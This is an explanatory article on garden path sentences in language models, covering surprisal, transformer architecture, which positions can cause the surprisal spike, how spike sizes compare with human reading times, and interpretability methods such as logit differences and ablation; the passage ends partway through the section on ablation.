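# Locating the parts of a language model that produce the surprisal spike in garden path sentences

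## Garden path sentences, surprisal and how a transformer predicts the next word

A garden path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose opening favours an analysis that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take "the deer" as what the man hunted. But that leaves "ran" without a subject, so they must end the first clause after "hunted" and make "the deer" the subject of the next. Psycholinguists have studied such sentences for decades because readers slow down at the word that rules out the first analysis. This slowdown can be measured, and it provides evidence of an analysis that can't be observed directly.

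Language models behave in a comparable way. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and models generally give "ran" a much lower probability in this sentence than in the same sentence with a comma after "hunted". This difference is visible in the model's output, but finding the parts of the network that produce the low probability requires examining its internal computations. Explaining how to do that takes some vocabulary from both fields.

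### Three ambiguities

Most work on garden path sentences in language models uses three kinds. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) illustrate them with sentences that share a noun phrase and a disambiguating word, the word that rules out the first analysis.

| Type | Sentence (*ambiguous region*, **disambiguating word**) | Cue that removes the ambiguity | First analysis | Correct analysis |
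|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked *the lamb* **remained** calm | a comma after "attacked" | the girl attacked the lamb | the girl attacked, and the lamb remained calm |
| NP/S | The girl found *the lamb* **remained** calm | "that" after "found" | the girl found the lamb | the girl found that the lamb remained calm |
| MV/RR | The girl *fed the lamb* **remained** calm | "who was" after "girl" | the girl gave the lamb food | someone fed the girl lamb, and the girl remained calm |

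The letters before the slash stand for the analysis readers prefer at first, and the letters after it stand for the correct one. In NP/Z, the verb has either a noun phrase (NP) as its object or no object (Z, for zero). In NP/S, the verb's complement is either a noun phrase or a whole sentence (S). In MV/RR, the first verb is either the main verb (MV) or part of a reduced relative clause (RR), which is a relative clause with words like "who was" left out. The deer sentence is an NP/Z sentence. Readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted (the object reading), but it is actually the subject of "ran" (the subject reading).

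In both NP/Z and NP/S sentences, a noun phrase that first looks like an object turns out to be a subject, but people find NP/Z harder, as van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) point out in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*. In MV/RR sentences, the verb changes its role instead. This ambiguity arises only because English uses one form, "fed", for both the past tense and the participle, so it can't occur with a verb like "give", which has separate forms, "gave" and "given".

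### Surprisal and the garden path effect

Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is in its context. For the word $w_i$ after the words $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ it is the negative logarithm of the probability:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Some studies use the natural logarithm and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Surprisal entered psycholinguistics with surprisal theory, the proposal that the time a reader spends on a word grows in proportion to its surprisal.

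The surprisal of "ran" alone is hard to interpret. Deer can do a great many things, so "ran" is fairly unlikely even in a sentence with no ambiguity. Researchers therefore subtract the surprisal of the same word in a matched sentence that contains the cue. The difference is the garden path effect:

$$S(\text{ran} \mid \text{While the man hunted the deer}) - S(\text{ran} \mid \text{While the man hunted, the deer})$$

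Because surprisal is a logarithm, this difference is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. An effect of 1 bit means "ran" is half as likely without the comma as with it, and an effect of 3 bits means it is an eighth as likely. Anything that makes "ran" less likely by the same factor in both sentences cancels out.

The first demonstrations in neural networks came before transformers were used for this purpose. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *Modeling garden path effects without explicit hierarchical syntax*, compared three grammar-based models with three LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. On 20 NP/S and 20 NP/Z sentences, all six models gave the disambiguating words higher surprisal in the ambiguous versions, even though the LSTMs were trained without grammatical annotation. The same year, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018)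 added the MV/RR type in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*.

A fuller behavioural study, *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019), tested two LSTMs trained on large corpora, one trained on a small corpus, and a recurrent neural network grammar, which predicts a parse of the sentence along with its words. All four showed the effect for both NP/Z and MV/RR sentences. In sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", leaving out "who was" raised the surprisal of "tripped" by 0.3 bits in the small LSTM and by 3.6 bits, roughly a twelvefold drop in probability, in an LSTM trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia.

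In two of their controls, some of the measured difference remained even though the grammar allowed only one analysis. When they replaced "brought" with "given", which can only be a participle, the effect shrank in the three stronger networks but did not disappear. When they replaced the verb of an NP/Z sentence with one that cannot take an object ("struggled" for "scratched"), only the two large LSTMs showed a reliably smaller effect. A component that contributes to the difference may therefore have nothing to do with the ambiguity.

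Futrell and colleagues reason that a network that shows the garden path effect must have held some syntactic state that the disambiguating word contradicted. They infer this from the network's behavior, which doesn't reveal where in the network that state is.

### The parts of a causal transformer

Almost all recent language models are transformers. They first split a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position. At each position, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and passes it through a stack of layers. Between layers, the vector at each position is called the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description that most interpretability research now uses, in which the residual stream does no processing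 itself and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head working at position $i$ computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. These weights sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, transforms it with a learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the step for all heads $h$ of a layer is

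$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{i,j}\, x_j W^h_{OV}$$

The condition $j \le i$ under the sum makes the transformer causal. A head at "deer" can draw on "hunted", but not the other way around.

The second part of the layer is the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + g(x_i^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

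The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compares the residual stream with many learned patterns, the function $g$ turns each match into an activation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ adds a corresponding vector for every active pattern. Each output of $g$ is a neuron. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. An MLP block at "deer" can use information from "hunted" only if attention heads have already moved it to "deer".

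After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then the surprisal of "ran" in nats is

$$S(\text{ran}) = \log \sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{ran}}$$

Under this formula, a component can produce a spike either by lowering the logit of "ran" or by raising the logits of its competitors. The second is plausible in NP/Z sentences. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) reports that the GPT-2 models it examined strongly favour a comma just before the disambiguating word, so a head that only raises the comma's logit would make "ran" more surprising.

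The additive design also makes it feasible to locate the source of the spike. The final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the heads and MLP blocks at that position have added, so each logit splits into one contribution per component. The split is exact only if the rescaling (layer normalisation) applied to the vector along the way is held fixed. It also covers only direct contributions, and a head at "hunted" can have a large effect on the logit without a direct term in the sum, by adding information that a later head uses.

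### Which positions can cause the spike

After the model processes "While the man hunted the deer", the vector at "deer" has passed through every layer, and the unembedding and softmax have turned it into a probability for each possible next token, including "ran". This fixes the surprisal of "ran" before "ran" enters the network, whether or not it turns out to be the next word.

When "ran" enters the model, the heads and MLP blocks at its position help predict the next word, "into". Nothing the model computes at "ran" can cause the spike at "ran". This follows from the definition of surprisal, in which Futrell and colleagues condition a word's probability on the network's state before it takes in that word. The same is true of their LSTMs and of transformers.

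This point is easy to miss because researchers usually run the whole sentence through the model at once and get activations for every position, including "ran", and a plot of surprisal shows the peak above "ran". Intervening on the activations at "ran" can change the surprisal of "into" and later words, but it doesn't change the peak at "ran".

The last step in producing the spike therefore always happens at the position of "deer". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an unrelated behaviour but treats the last input position as the natural place to look for the same reason, that no other position has access to the entire context. Earlier positions can still hold part of the cause, since heads at "deer" fetch information from them. The matched sentence, which has a comma after "hunted", helps narrow down which positions matter. Both versions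 begin "While the man hunted", and no later word can alter the states at those four words, so these states are identical in both. The garden path effect is a difference between the two versions, so it has to arise after "hunted", from the state at the comma, which only one version has, and from what the model computes at "the" and "deer". The state at "hunted" may well carry the information that this verb often takes an object, but it does so equally in both versions.

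Because of the same causal restriction, the model never revises an earlier state. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, illustrates this with the deer sentence. When the model reaches "ran", it has already computed the states of "the deer" under the object analysis, and those states stay in the context unchanged. Only states from "ran" onwards can encode the corrected analysis, and the model may use either set of states when it processes later words.

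In a causal transformer, a word's state stays fixed as later words arrive. This isn't true of bidirectional transformers, in which every position can draw on words to its right. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) reran bidirectional models from scratch each time a sentence grew by a word. In the unambiguous versions of MV/RR and NP/S sentences, the arrival of the next word moved a word's final-layer state in BERT by an average cosine distance of 0.38 to 0.39, and the word after that moved it by another 0.09 to 0.10.

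Position therefore helps to distinguish three things that are easily confused. How strongly the model favours the object reading depends on its states up to "deer", the spike depends on its output at "deer", and recovery can only show from "ran" onwards. In their 2018 paper, Futrell and colleagues tested for recovery by comparing surprisal after the disambiguating word in the ambiguous and control sentences. They took equal surprisal to mean that the network had revised its analysis. In both of their LSTMs surprisal still differed, which they took as a sign that recovery might be incomplete.

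One qualification concerns words and tokens. If a model's vocabulary splits the disambiguating word into pieces, the model predicts the second piece at the position of the first, and that part of the word's surprisal does arise inside the word. Common verbs such as "ran" are usually a single token. A less obvious complication comes from the space between words. In most current vocabularies the space belongs to the front of the following token, so the usual calculation charges the improbability of a space after "deer", where the model favours a comma, to "ran". Oh and Schuler and, independently, Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, proposed a correction that charges each space to the word before it:

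$$P_{\text{corrected}}(\text{ran}) = P(\text{ran}) \cdot \frac{P(\text{space after ran})}{P(\text{space after deer})}$$

The correction lowers the surprisal of the disambiguating word in NP/Z sentences, and Oh and Schuler found that it also lowers the reading-time effects that GPT-2 surprisal predicts on the two words after the disambiguating word. It includes the probability of a space after "ran", which the model computes at "ran". Where another word is almost certain to follow, that probability is close to 1 and has little effect on the surprisal. Still, the position rule holds strictly only for the uncorrected surprisal of a single-token word.

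### Serial and parallel parsing, reanalysis and repair

Studies of language models have borrowed several terms from a long dispute about human readers. A serial parser keeps one analysis of the sentence at a time, while a parallel parser keeps several and gives each a weight. In intermediate accounts, readers keep a few analyses and drop the rest.

Van Schijndel and Linzen sort the theories by how they explain the slowdown at the disambiguating word. In two-stage accounts, the reader has dropped the correct analysis, or never considered it, and needs extra time to construct it once the preferred one fails. In one-stage accounts, the reader keeps every analysis throughout, and the disambiguating word is slow to read just because the only analysis it fits has a low weight. Surprisal theory is a one-stage account. It is attractive because predictability affects reading times everywhere, so garden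 path sentences would need no separate mechanism.

"Reanalysis" often means any processing that follows the first parse. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses the term more narrowly and contrasts it with repair. In "The guitarist knew the song was too long", a reader who repairs keeps the existing structure and moves "the song" from object of "knew" to subject of "was", while a reader who reanalyses goes back and parses the words again.

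In a causal transformer, these terms apply at different positions. Whether the model is serial or parallel depends on its states before the disambiguating word, which directly affect the size of the spike. Timkey and colleagues could test this in recurrent neural network grammars because the analyses there are explicit. The garden path effect grew when they removed every parse except those with the wrong analysis. Repair and reanalysis, if a transformer does anything of the kind, can begin only at the disambiguating word, and neither can overwrite what the model has stored at "deer". The nearest equivalent is a new state at "ran" or later that draws on "hunted" and "deer" again and encodes a different relation between them. This would not change the surprisal of "ran". A person's reading time at "ran", however, may include time spent recovering from the wrong analysis, which is one possible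 explanation for why human garden path effects are so much larger than model surprisal predicts.

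## What the surprisal spike consists of and whether it is a failure

The surprisal of "ran" is one number, and a model can reach it in more than one way. When the words so far allow several analyses, the probability of the next word is a weighted average of its probabilities under each of them:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{a} P(w \mid a, \text{context})\, P(a \mid \text{context})$$

The sum runs over the analyses $a$. The first factor is how likely the word would be if analysis $a$ were correct, and the second is the weight of $a$ given the words so far. Either factor can make the total low, and someone searching a network for the cause would look for different things depending on which factor was responsible.

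### Two ways to get the same spike

Take the deer sentence with some invented numbers. After "While the man hunted the deer", a model gives the object reading a weight of 0.95 and the subject reading a weight of 0.05. Under the subject reading "ran" has a probability of 0.04. Under the object reading it ought to be impossible, but a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so let it be 0.0001. Then

$$P(\text{ran}) = 0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.002095$$

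which is a surprisal of 8.90 bits. About 95% of that probability comes from the subject reading, in spite of its small weight. A comma after "hunted" raises the weight of the subject reading to 0.98 and lowers the surprisal to 4.67 bits, so the garden path effect is 4.23 bits.

| Case | Weight of object reading | Weight of subject reading | "ran" under object reading | "ran" under subject reading | Surprisal of "ran" (bits) |
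|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 4.67 |
| No comma, weights shift | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 8.90 |
| No comma, word probability shifts | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 8.92 |
| No comma, object reading only | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 13.29 |

In the second row, the whole effect comes from the weights. In the third, the model has the right analysis, with the same weights as if there were a comma, but gives "ran" a low probability under that analysis. This could happen if the model treated "the deer" as a subject but made poor use of the noun when predicting its verb. The two surprisals are almost identical, but explaining the second row means looking for components that decide between object and subject, while explaining the third means looking for components that predict a verb from its subject.

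Comparing "ran" with other verbs helps to tell these cases apart. If the subject reading loses weight, every verb that could follow "the deer" becomes less likely by about the same factor, so the ratio of the probability of "ran" to that of, say, "slept" hardly changes. If only the probability of "ran" under the subject reading falls, the ratio changes. An experimenter who ablates a component and records only the surprisal of "ran" can't tell which of these happened.

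A transformer need not compute this sum. The equation holds for any joint distribution over words and analyses, but a transformer outputs only the left-hand side and is trained without labels for the analyses. Timkey and colleagues point out that the best possible next-word prediction requires averaging over analyses, implicitly or explicitly, and there is evidence, discussed later, that transformers represent both readings. Even so, the terms of the sum may not correspond to parts of the network. Heads and MLP blocks add to logits, which multiplies probabilities (before the softmax rescales everything), whereas the sum over analyses adds probabilities. So a network could behave exactly as in the second row without separate components for the 0.95 and the 0.05.

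### The spike is much too small to match human readers

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) has the best data on how big the effect is in a real model and whether it is the right size. In the study, 2,000 people read sentences one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal each new word. The materials included 24 matched sets of NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR sentences, mixed in with ordinary sentences from a corpus. Huang and colleagues used the ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then applied that rate to the garden path sentences. Under surprisal theory, the same rate should hold for both.

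GPT-2's surprisal spike predicts a much smaller slowdown than people show in MV/RR sentences. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the disambiguating word and the two words after it when "who was" was missing. GPT-2's surprisal on the same words rose by about 4 bits. Simplifying the regression somewhat, Timkey and colleagues put the rate at roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, which predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. At that rate, a 300-millisecond slowdown would take 150 bits. No effect in the table is near that size, and even a model that had dropped the subject reading altogether would show an effect of only 8.62 bits.

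One possible explanation is that people keep fewer analyses in mind than language models do. Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which give a next-word probability for each parse. After each word, a search procedure keeps only the most probable parses, and the beam width is the number it keeps. The team tried twelve widths, from 1 to 1,000, in 20 trained networks.

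The effect was largest when the beam kept between 2 and 10 parses, and it shrank to a plateau as the beam widened. A beam width of 1 gave the smallest effects, because the only surviving parse was generally so poor that the disambiguating word fitted badly in both the ambiguous sentence and its control.

Even with a beam of 1,000 parses, often every parse had the wrong analysis. Timkey and colleagues therefore added two conditions in which they chose the parses by hand. In the first, they sorted the 1,000 parses by analysis and computed surprisal only from those with the wrong analysis, as in the last row of the table. In the second, they made sure a correct parse was present by parsing a sentence whose verb can't take an object ("Because the suspect died the file deserved further investigation") and then putting the original verb, "changed", back into the parse. The first condition gave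 the larger effect, but even that was orders of magnitude smaller than the effect in human reading times.

This points to the role of the word's probability under the *wrong* analysis. Timkey and colleagues conclude that their networks give the disambiguating word too much probability under that analysis, which makes the word ungrammatical. If a model has committed to the object reading, this probability alone determines the surprisal, and the spike grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It hardly matters if the model has kept the subject reading, since changing 0.0001 to zero in the second row of the table only raises the surprisal from 8.90 to 8.97 bits.

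Reading times on ordinary sentences are also evidence against the idea that people simply have narrow beams. Surprisal predicted these times better as the beam widened, though widening it beyond about 25 parses helped little. If a reader's capacity is fixed, the beam width that best fits everyday reading should also give the largest garden path effects, but it doesn't.

### A model trained to have human-sized spikes

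These results all come from models trained to predict text, so some other predictor might still have spikes of the right size. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the sentences and reading times from Huang and colleagues' experiment. At each step they fitted a regression from surprisal to reading time on the words outside the disambiguating region, used it to predict reading times inside the region as well, and adjusted the model to reduce the squared error. A penalty kept the regression coefficients near their original values. Without it, the model reduced the error by lowering surprisal outside the region, which raised the number of milliseconds per bit.

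They had only 23 usable sets of sentences, so they trained 23 times and held out a different set each time. The training sentences had no ambiguous verbs or disambiguating-region words in common with the test sentences.

| Share of human slowdown predicted by GPT-2 small, one word after the disambiguating word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

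The fine-tuned models also predicted the correct order of difficulty. People slow down most on MV/RR and least on NP/S, whereas the original model predicted the most difficulty for NP/Z. Fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of reading times on three corpora of ordinary text as well.

Memorising three sentence patterns can't fully explain this, since training on one type carried over to the others. A model trained on MV/RR alone predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds on NP/S sentences, up from 9.6, and 48.9 on NP/Z, up from 18.1. The method had limited success with relative clauses. People are slower at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and most researchers attribute this to memory rather than prediction. When Yoshida and colleagues trained on that contrast, their best model captured 22% of the difference, and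 predictions for ordinary text mostly got worse.

So the failure of off-the-shelf models is weaker evidence against surprisal theory than it seemed. But if a modeller may adjust the probabilities until they fit the reading times, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem, and *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes the same objection. They propose either restricting how a model may get its probabilities, for example by training only on as much text as a person encounters, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing parses.

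There is another reason to doubt that human-sized spikes are the right target. Key-press times combine everything a reader does at a word into one number. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated the parts by tracking the eyes of 368 people and comparing the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. Surprisal largely accounted for the extra time readers spent on the disambiguating word before moving on to the next one. But none of the 409 sets accounted for how often readers jumped back, or for how long they then spent rereading.

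This evidence suggests that the spike in an ordinary language model is about the right size for the surprise itself, and that the rest of the slowdown comes from a later stage in which readers notice the error and repair it. If so, the fine-tuned models may have learned to adjust their word probabilities to account for repair time. What changed inside these models is still an open question, which Yoshida and colleagues left for later work. Comparing GPT-2 small before and after fine-tuning would help locate the spike, because the two networks have the same design but very different spikes.

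### Syntactic surprisal and Syntactic Belief Update

Surprisal reflects both how unexpected a structure is and how unexpected a word is. "Microbes" is surprising almost anywhere because it is rare, even where the sentence requires a noun. Two groups have tried to measure the structural part alone, and one could look for either measure in a network instead of the spike.

The older one is the syntactic surprisal of Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*. It relies on supertags, detailed part-of-speech labels that record what a word combines with. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree", where it needs only a subject, and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", where it also takes an object. Arehalli and colleagues trained four LSTMs to predict supertags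 as well as words. Because a word's supertag may still be uncertain after one has read the word, they averaged over the possibilities:

$$S_{\text{syn}}(w_i) = -\log \sum_{c} P(c \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\, P(c \mid w_1 \ldots w_i)$$

Here $c$ is a possible supertag of word $i$. The first factor is the probability of $c$ before the word appears, and the second is the probability of $c$ afterwards. Replacing ordinary surprisal with this measure raised the predicted slowdown at the disambiguating word by 1.5 to 2.9 milliseconds. Even with both measures together, the predicted slowdowns were still an order of magnitude smaller than those of human readers.

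Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, find fault with that formula. Its value is above zero even when the word changes nothing about the probabilities of the supertags, and a new word can't revise the supertags of earlier words, which is exactly what a garden path sentence requires. They measure how far the word shifts the probabilities of whole parse trees. If $q$ is the distribution over trees before the word and $p$ the distribution after it, the Syntactic Belief Update is the Rényi divergence

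$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_{y} p(y) \left( \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

where $y$ runs over the trees. It is zero if the word changes nothing. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more importance to the most probable trees, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the measure becomes the more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence. In that special case, surprisal splits exactly into two parts:

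$$S(w_i) = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid y, w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

The first part of the surprisal is the shift in belief about the sentence's structure. The second is how surprising the word would still be if the structure were known, averaged over the updated beliefs.

This split separates the two kinds of spike in the table. Where the weights shift, "ran" raises the weight on the subject reading from 0.05 to about 0.95, and the belief update accounts for roughly 3.8 of the 4.2 bits of the garden path effect. Where only the word's probability shifts, "ran" confirms the reading that already had more weight, so the belief update is about 0.02 bits and nearly all the surprisal is in the second part.

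To apply the measure to human data, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a bidirectional transformer, as a parser that sees the words so far and a mask for each word still to come. Belief update was the only one of the three measures to reproduce the order NP/S, NP/Z, MV/RR. Ordinary surprisal ranked MV/RR and NP/S equally, and supertags did not separate NP/Z from MV/RR. Larger values of $\alpha$ brought the predictions closer to the human slowdowns, though still below them. Within one type, however, belief update was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences people find hardest, and syntactic surprisal generally did slightly better. Belief update seems to capture the differences between constructions but little of the variation among sentences of the same type.

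Unlike surprisal, both measures compare beliefs before the word with beliefs after it. This matters for locating them because, in a causal transformer, the beliefs after "ran" would have to come from the state at "ran", which isn't used to compute the surprisal of "ran".

### A good predictor should be surprised

The spike is probably not a mistake by the standard that language models train on. A predictor is calibrated if the words to which it gives a probability of 1 in 480, roughly the probability of "ran" in the worked example, turn up about once in 480 times. If 95% of the texts that begin "While the man hunted the deer" go on to treat the deer as the thing hunted, a weight of 0.95 on that reading is correct, and the high surprisal of "ran" is a result of predicting those texts well. A model that gave the subject reading a weight of 0.98 there, as if it had seen a comma, would have no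 spike, but its surprisal would be up to 5.1 bits higher per sentence on average.

A weight as high as 0.95 on the object reading could be reasonable. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports that "hunt" has a direct object in only about 40% of its uses on Wikipedia. To raise that 40% to 0.95, "the deer" with no comma before it would have to be 28 times as likely under the object reading as under the subject reading. That ratio is plausible because a writer who meant the subject reading would normally put in the comma. Much of the spike in NP/Z sentences may therefore come from a sound inference based on missing punctuation.

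The fine-tuning experiment supports this view, because GPT-2 small became worse at prediction as it acquired human-sized spikes. Its perplexity on a corpus of stories rose from 53 to 80, an increase in average surprisal of about 0.6 bits per token. Its accuracy on a test of grammatical knowledge fell from 82% to 80%. Some of this decline probably has nothing to do with garden paths, since the training raised surprisal generally.

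None of this proves that a particular model's spike is the correct size. Showing an error would require comparing the model's probability for a verb with how often such openings actually continue with one. The reading-time studies use a different standard, human reading times. The closest thing to a clear error is the effect that remained in Futrell and colleagues' unambiguous control sentences with "given".

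### Failing to recover is a separate matter

After "ran", the object reading is no longer a reasonable guess. A model that still relies on it has failed, but the spike alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, studied both stages in 100 pairs of sentences. They compared causal models with masked models, which fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides. The average spike was 3.09 in the causal models and 1.32 in the masked ones. On NP/Z sentences, it was 6.18 in the causal models and 2.51 in the masked ones. We would expect this difference if the spike comes from missing information, since a verb in the gap is not very surprising when "into the woods" is visible. The comparison is loose, though, because Baitalik and Datta warn that the two kinds of score are not on a common scale, and only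 two causal models, GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, passed their checks for faulty output. The masked models also varied widely on NP/Z sentences, from 4.33 in RoBERTa to −0.15 in DeBERTa.

The recovery measure adds up the excess surprisal over a window of words, giving 4.79 for GPT-2 and 4.87 for GPT-2-medium. The algorithm starts this window at the disambiguating word, so the totals include the spike and are a poor guide to what happens after it.

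Questions about meaning are more direct. Amouyal and colleagues showed people one sentence, such as the deer sentence, and asked either "Did the deer run into the woods?" or "Did the man hunt the deer?" People answered 95.4% of the first kind correctly but 37.0% of the second. Language models received the sentence and question together, after a few worked examples without garden paths. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. These were 2024 models, so the score is weak evidence about current ones.

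The low human score is partly due to how the answers were marked. Amouyal and colleagues counted "yes" as wrong, although they note that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", since the man may well have been hunting that deer. People often said yes even to "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path. For plausible sentences of this kind, the difference between the two word orders fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Making the sentence less plausible by replacing "the deer" with "the child" raised accuracy, and this effect was larger than that of word order. So a wrong answer can come from guessing about the scene, without a misparse or a surprisal spike.

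Verbs like "wash" make a cleaner test. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, so the answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is no. Word order had a large and highly significant effect on people with these sentences, and the models showed the same pattern. This suggests that part of the first analysis persists after the disambiguating word.

A paraphrasing task avoids the trouble with "not necessarily". Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two. For the deer sentence, the right answer is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models scored above 90% when the clauses came in the unambiguous order, and every model did worse on the garden path order. The models had the whole sentence in context when they answered, including the verb that rules out the object reading, so these errors must come at least partly from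 what the models do from "ran" onwards, after the spike.

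## How to set up the experiment: ablation, activation patching and probing

The surprisal of "ran" depends only on the words before it, so the input for an experiment on the spike can end at "deer". The experimenter runs the model on "While the man hunted the deer" (the ambiguous run) and "While the man hunted, the deer" (the unambiguous run), saves the activations from both, and records the probability of "ran" as the next word. With the invented numbers used earlier, the surprisals are 8.90 and 4.67 bits, so the garden path effect is 4.23 bits. Most of the methods below change something inside the model during one run and measure how much of the 4.23-bit effect the change removes or produces. Testing what persists after "ran" requires a different contrast, measured on a later sentence.

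The states at "While the man hunted" are the same for both sentences in the pair, so copying one of them from one run to the other should not change the output. If it does, the code has a bug.

### Choosing what to measure

The surprisal of "ran" is what needs explaining, but it is an awkward measure for dividing credit among components. It depends on the logit of every word in the vocabulary, whereas the log odds between two possible next words depend on only two logits:

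$$\log \frac{P(\text{ran})}{P(\text{comma})} = z_{\text{ran}} - z_{\text{comma}}$$

The difference between two words' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the sum over the vocabulary is the same for both words and cancels. Each logit is a sum of contributions from heads and MLP blocks, so the logit difference is too, as long as layer normalisation is held fixed. A component that directly adds 1 to the difference therefore adds 1 whatever the other components contribute. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) prefers the logit difference partly for this reason.

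The same change in a logit can change surprisal by different amounts, depending on the tokens' initial probabilities. Suppose a head raises the logit of a comma after "deer" by 1 and does nothing else. The surprisal of "ran" rises by 0.89 bits if the comma's initial probability was 0.5, but by only 0.12 bits if it was 0.05. In both cases, the log odds of "ran" against the comma fall by 1 nat (1.44 bits), and the log odds of "ran" against "slept" don't change. Recording all three measures shows that the head acts on the comma and has no direct effect on verbs.

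The rival word should fit only the wrong analysis. A comma after "deer" is a reasonable choice for NP/Z sentences because it closes the clause "While the man hunted the deer". Hanna and Mueller used a comma for NP/Z and a full stop for NP/S, and measured the difference in probability between that punctuation mark and "was", which represented the correct analysis. They acknowledge that one word captures only part of a reading's probability. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) handles a similar problem by summing the probabilities of a set of continuations for each reading. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, varied the output words within each construction because using a single word could lead them to a mechanism specific to that word.

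Differences in probability are easy to understand but can hide large effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A probability also can't fall below zero, which limits how much of a decrease can show up. Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran into this limit in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went somewhere together and that John then handed something over, and it has to supply the recipient's name, "Mary". One head is known to make the right name less likely. But in the run they were patching, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so the head could not lower it by more than 0.03. They detected the head with the logit difference but not with the probability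 measure. "Ran" starts at 0.002 in the ambiguous run, so its probability has even less room to fall.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve when the rival word's logit falls. A patch that damages the model often has this effect, since it flattens the whole distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits or log probabilities as well. They also warn that log probability stops responding once a word is nearly certain, but the probability of "ran" never exceeds 0.04 here, so surprisal is still usable.

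### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the network run on. The experimenter has to put something in its place, and there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of sentences.
- Resample ablation replaces it with its value on one other sentence.

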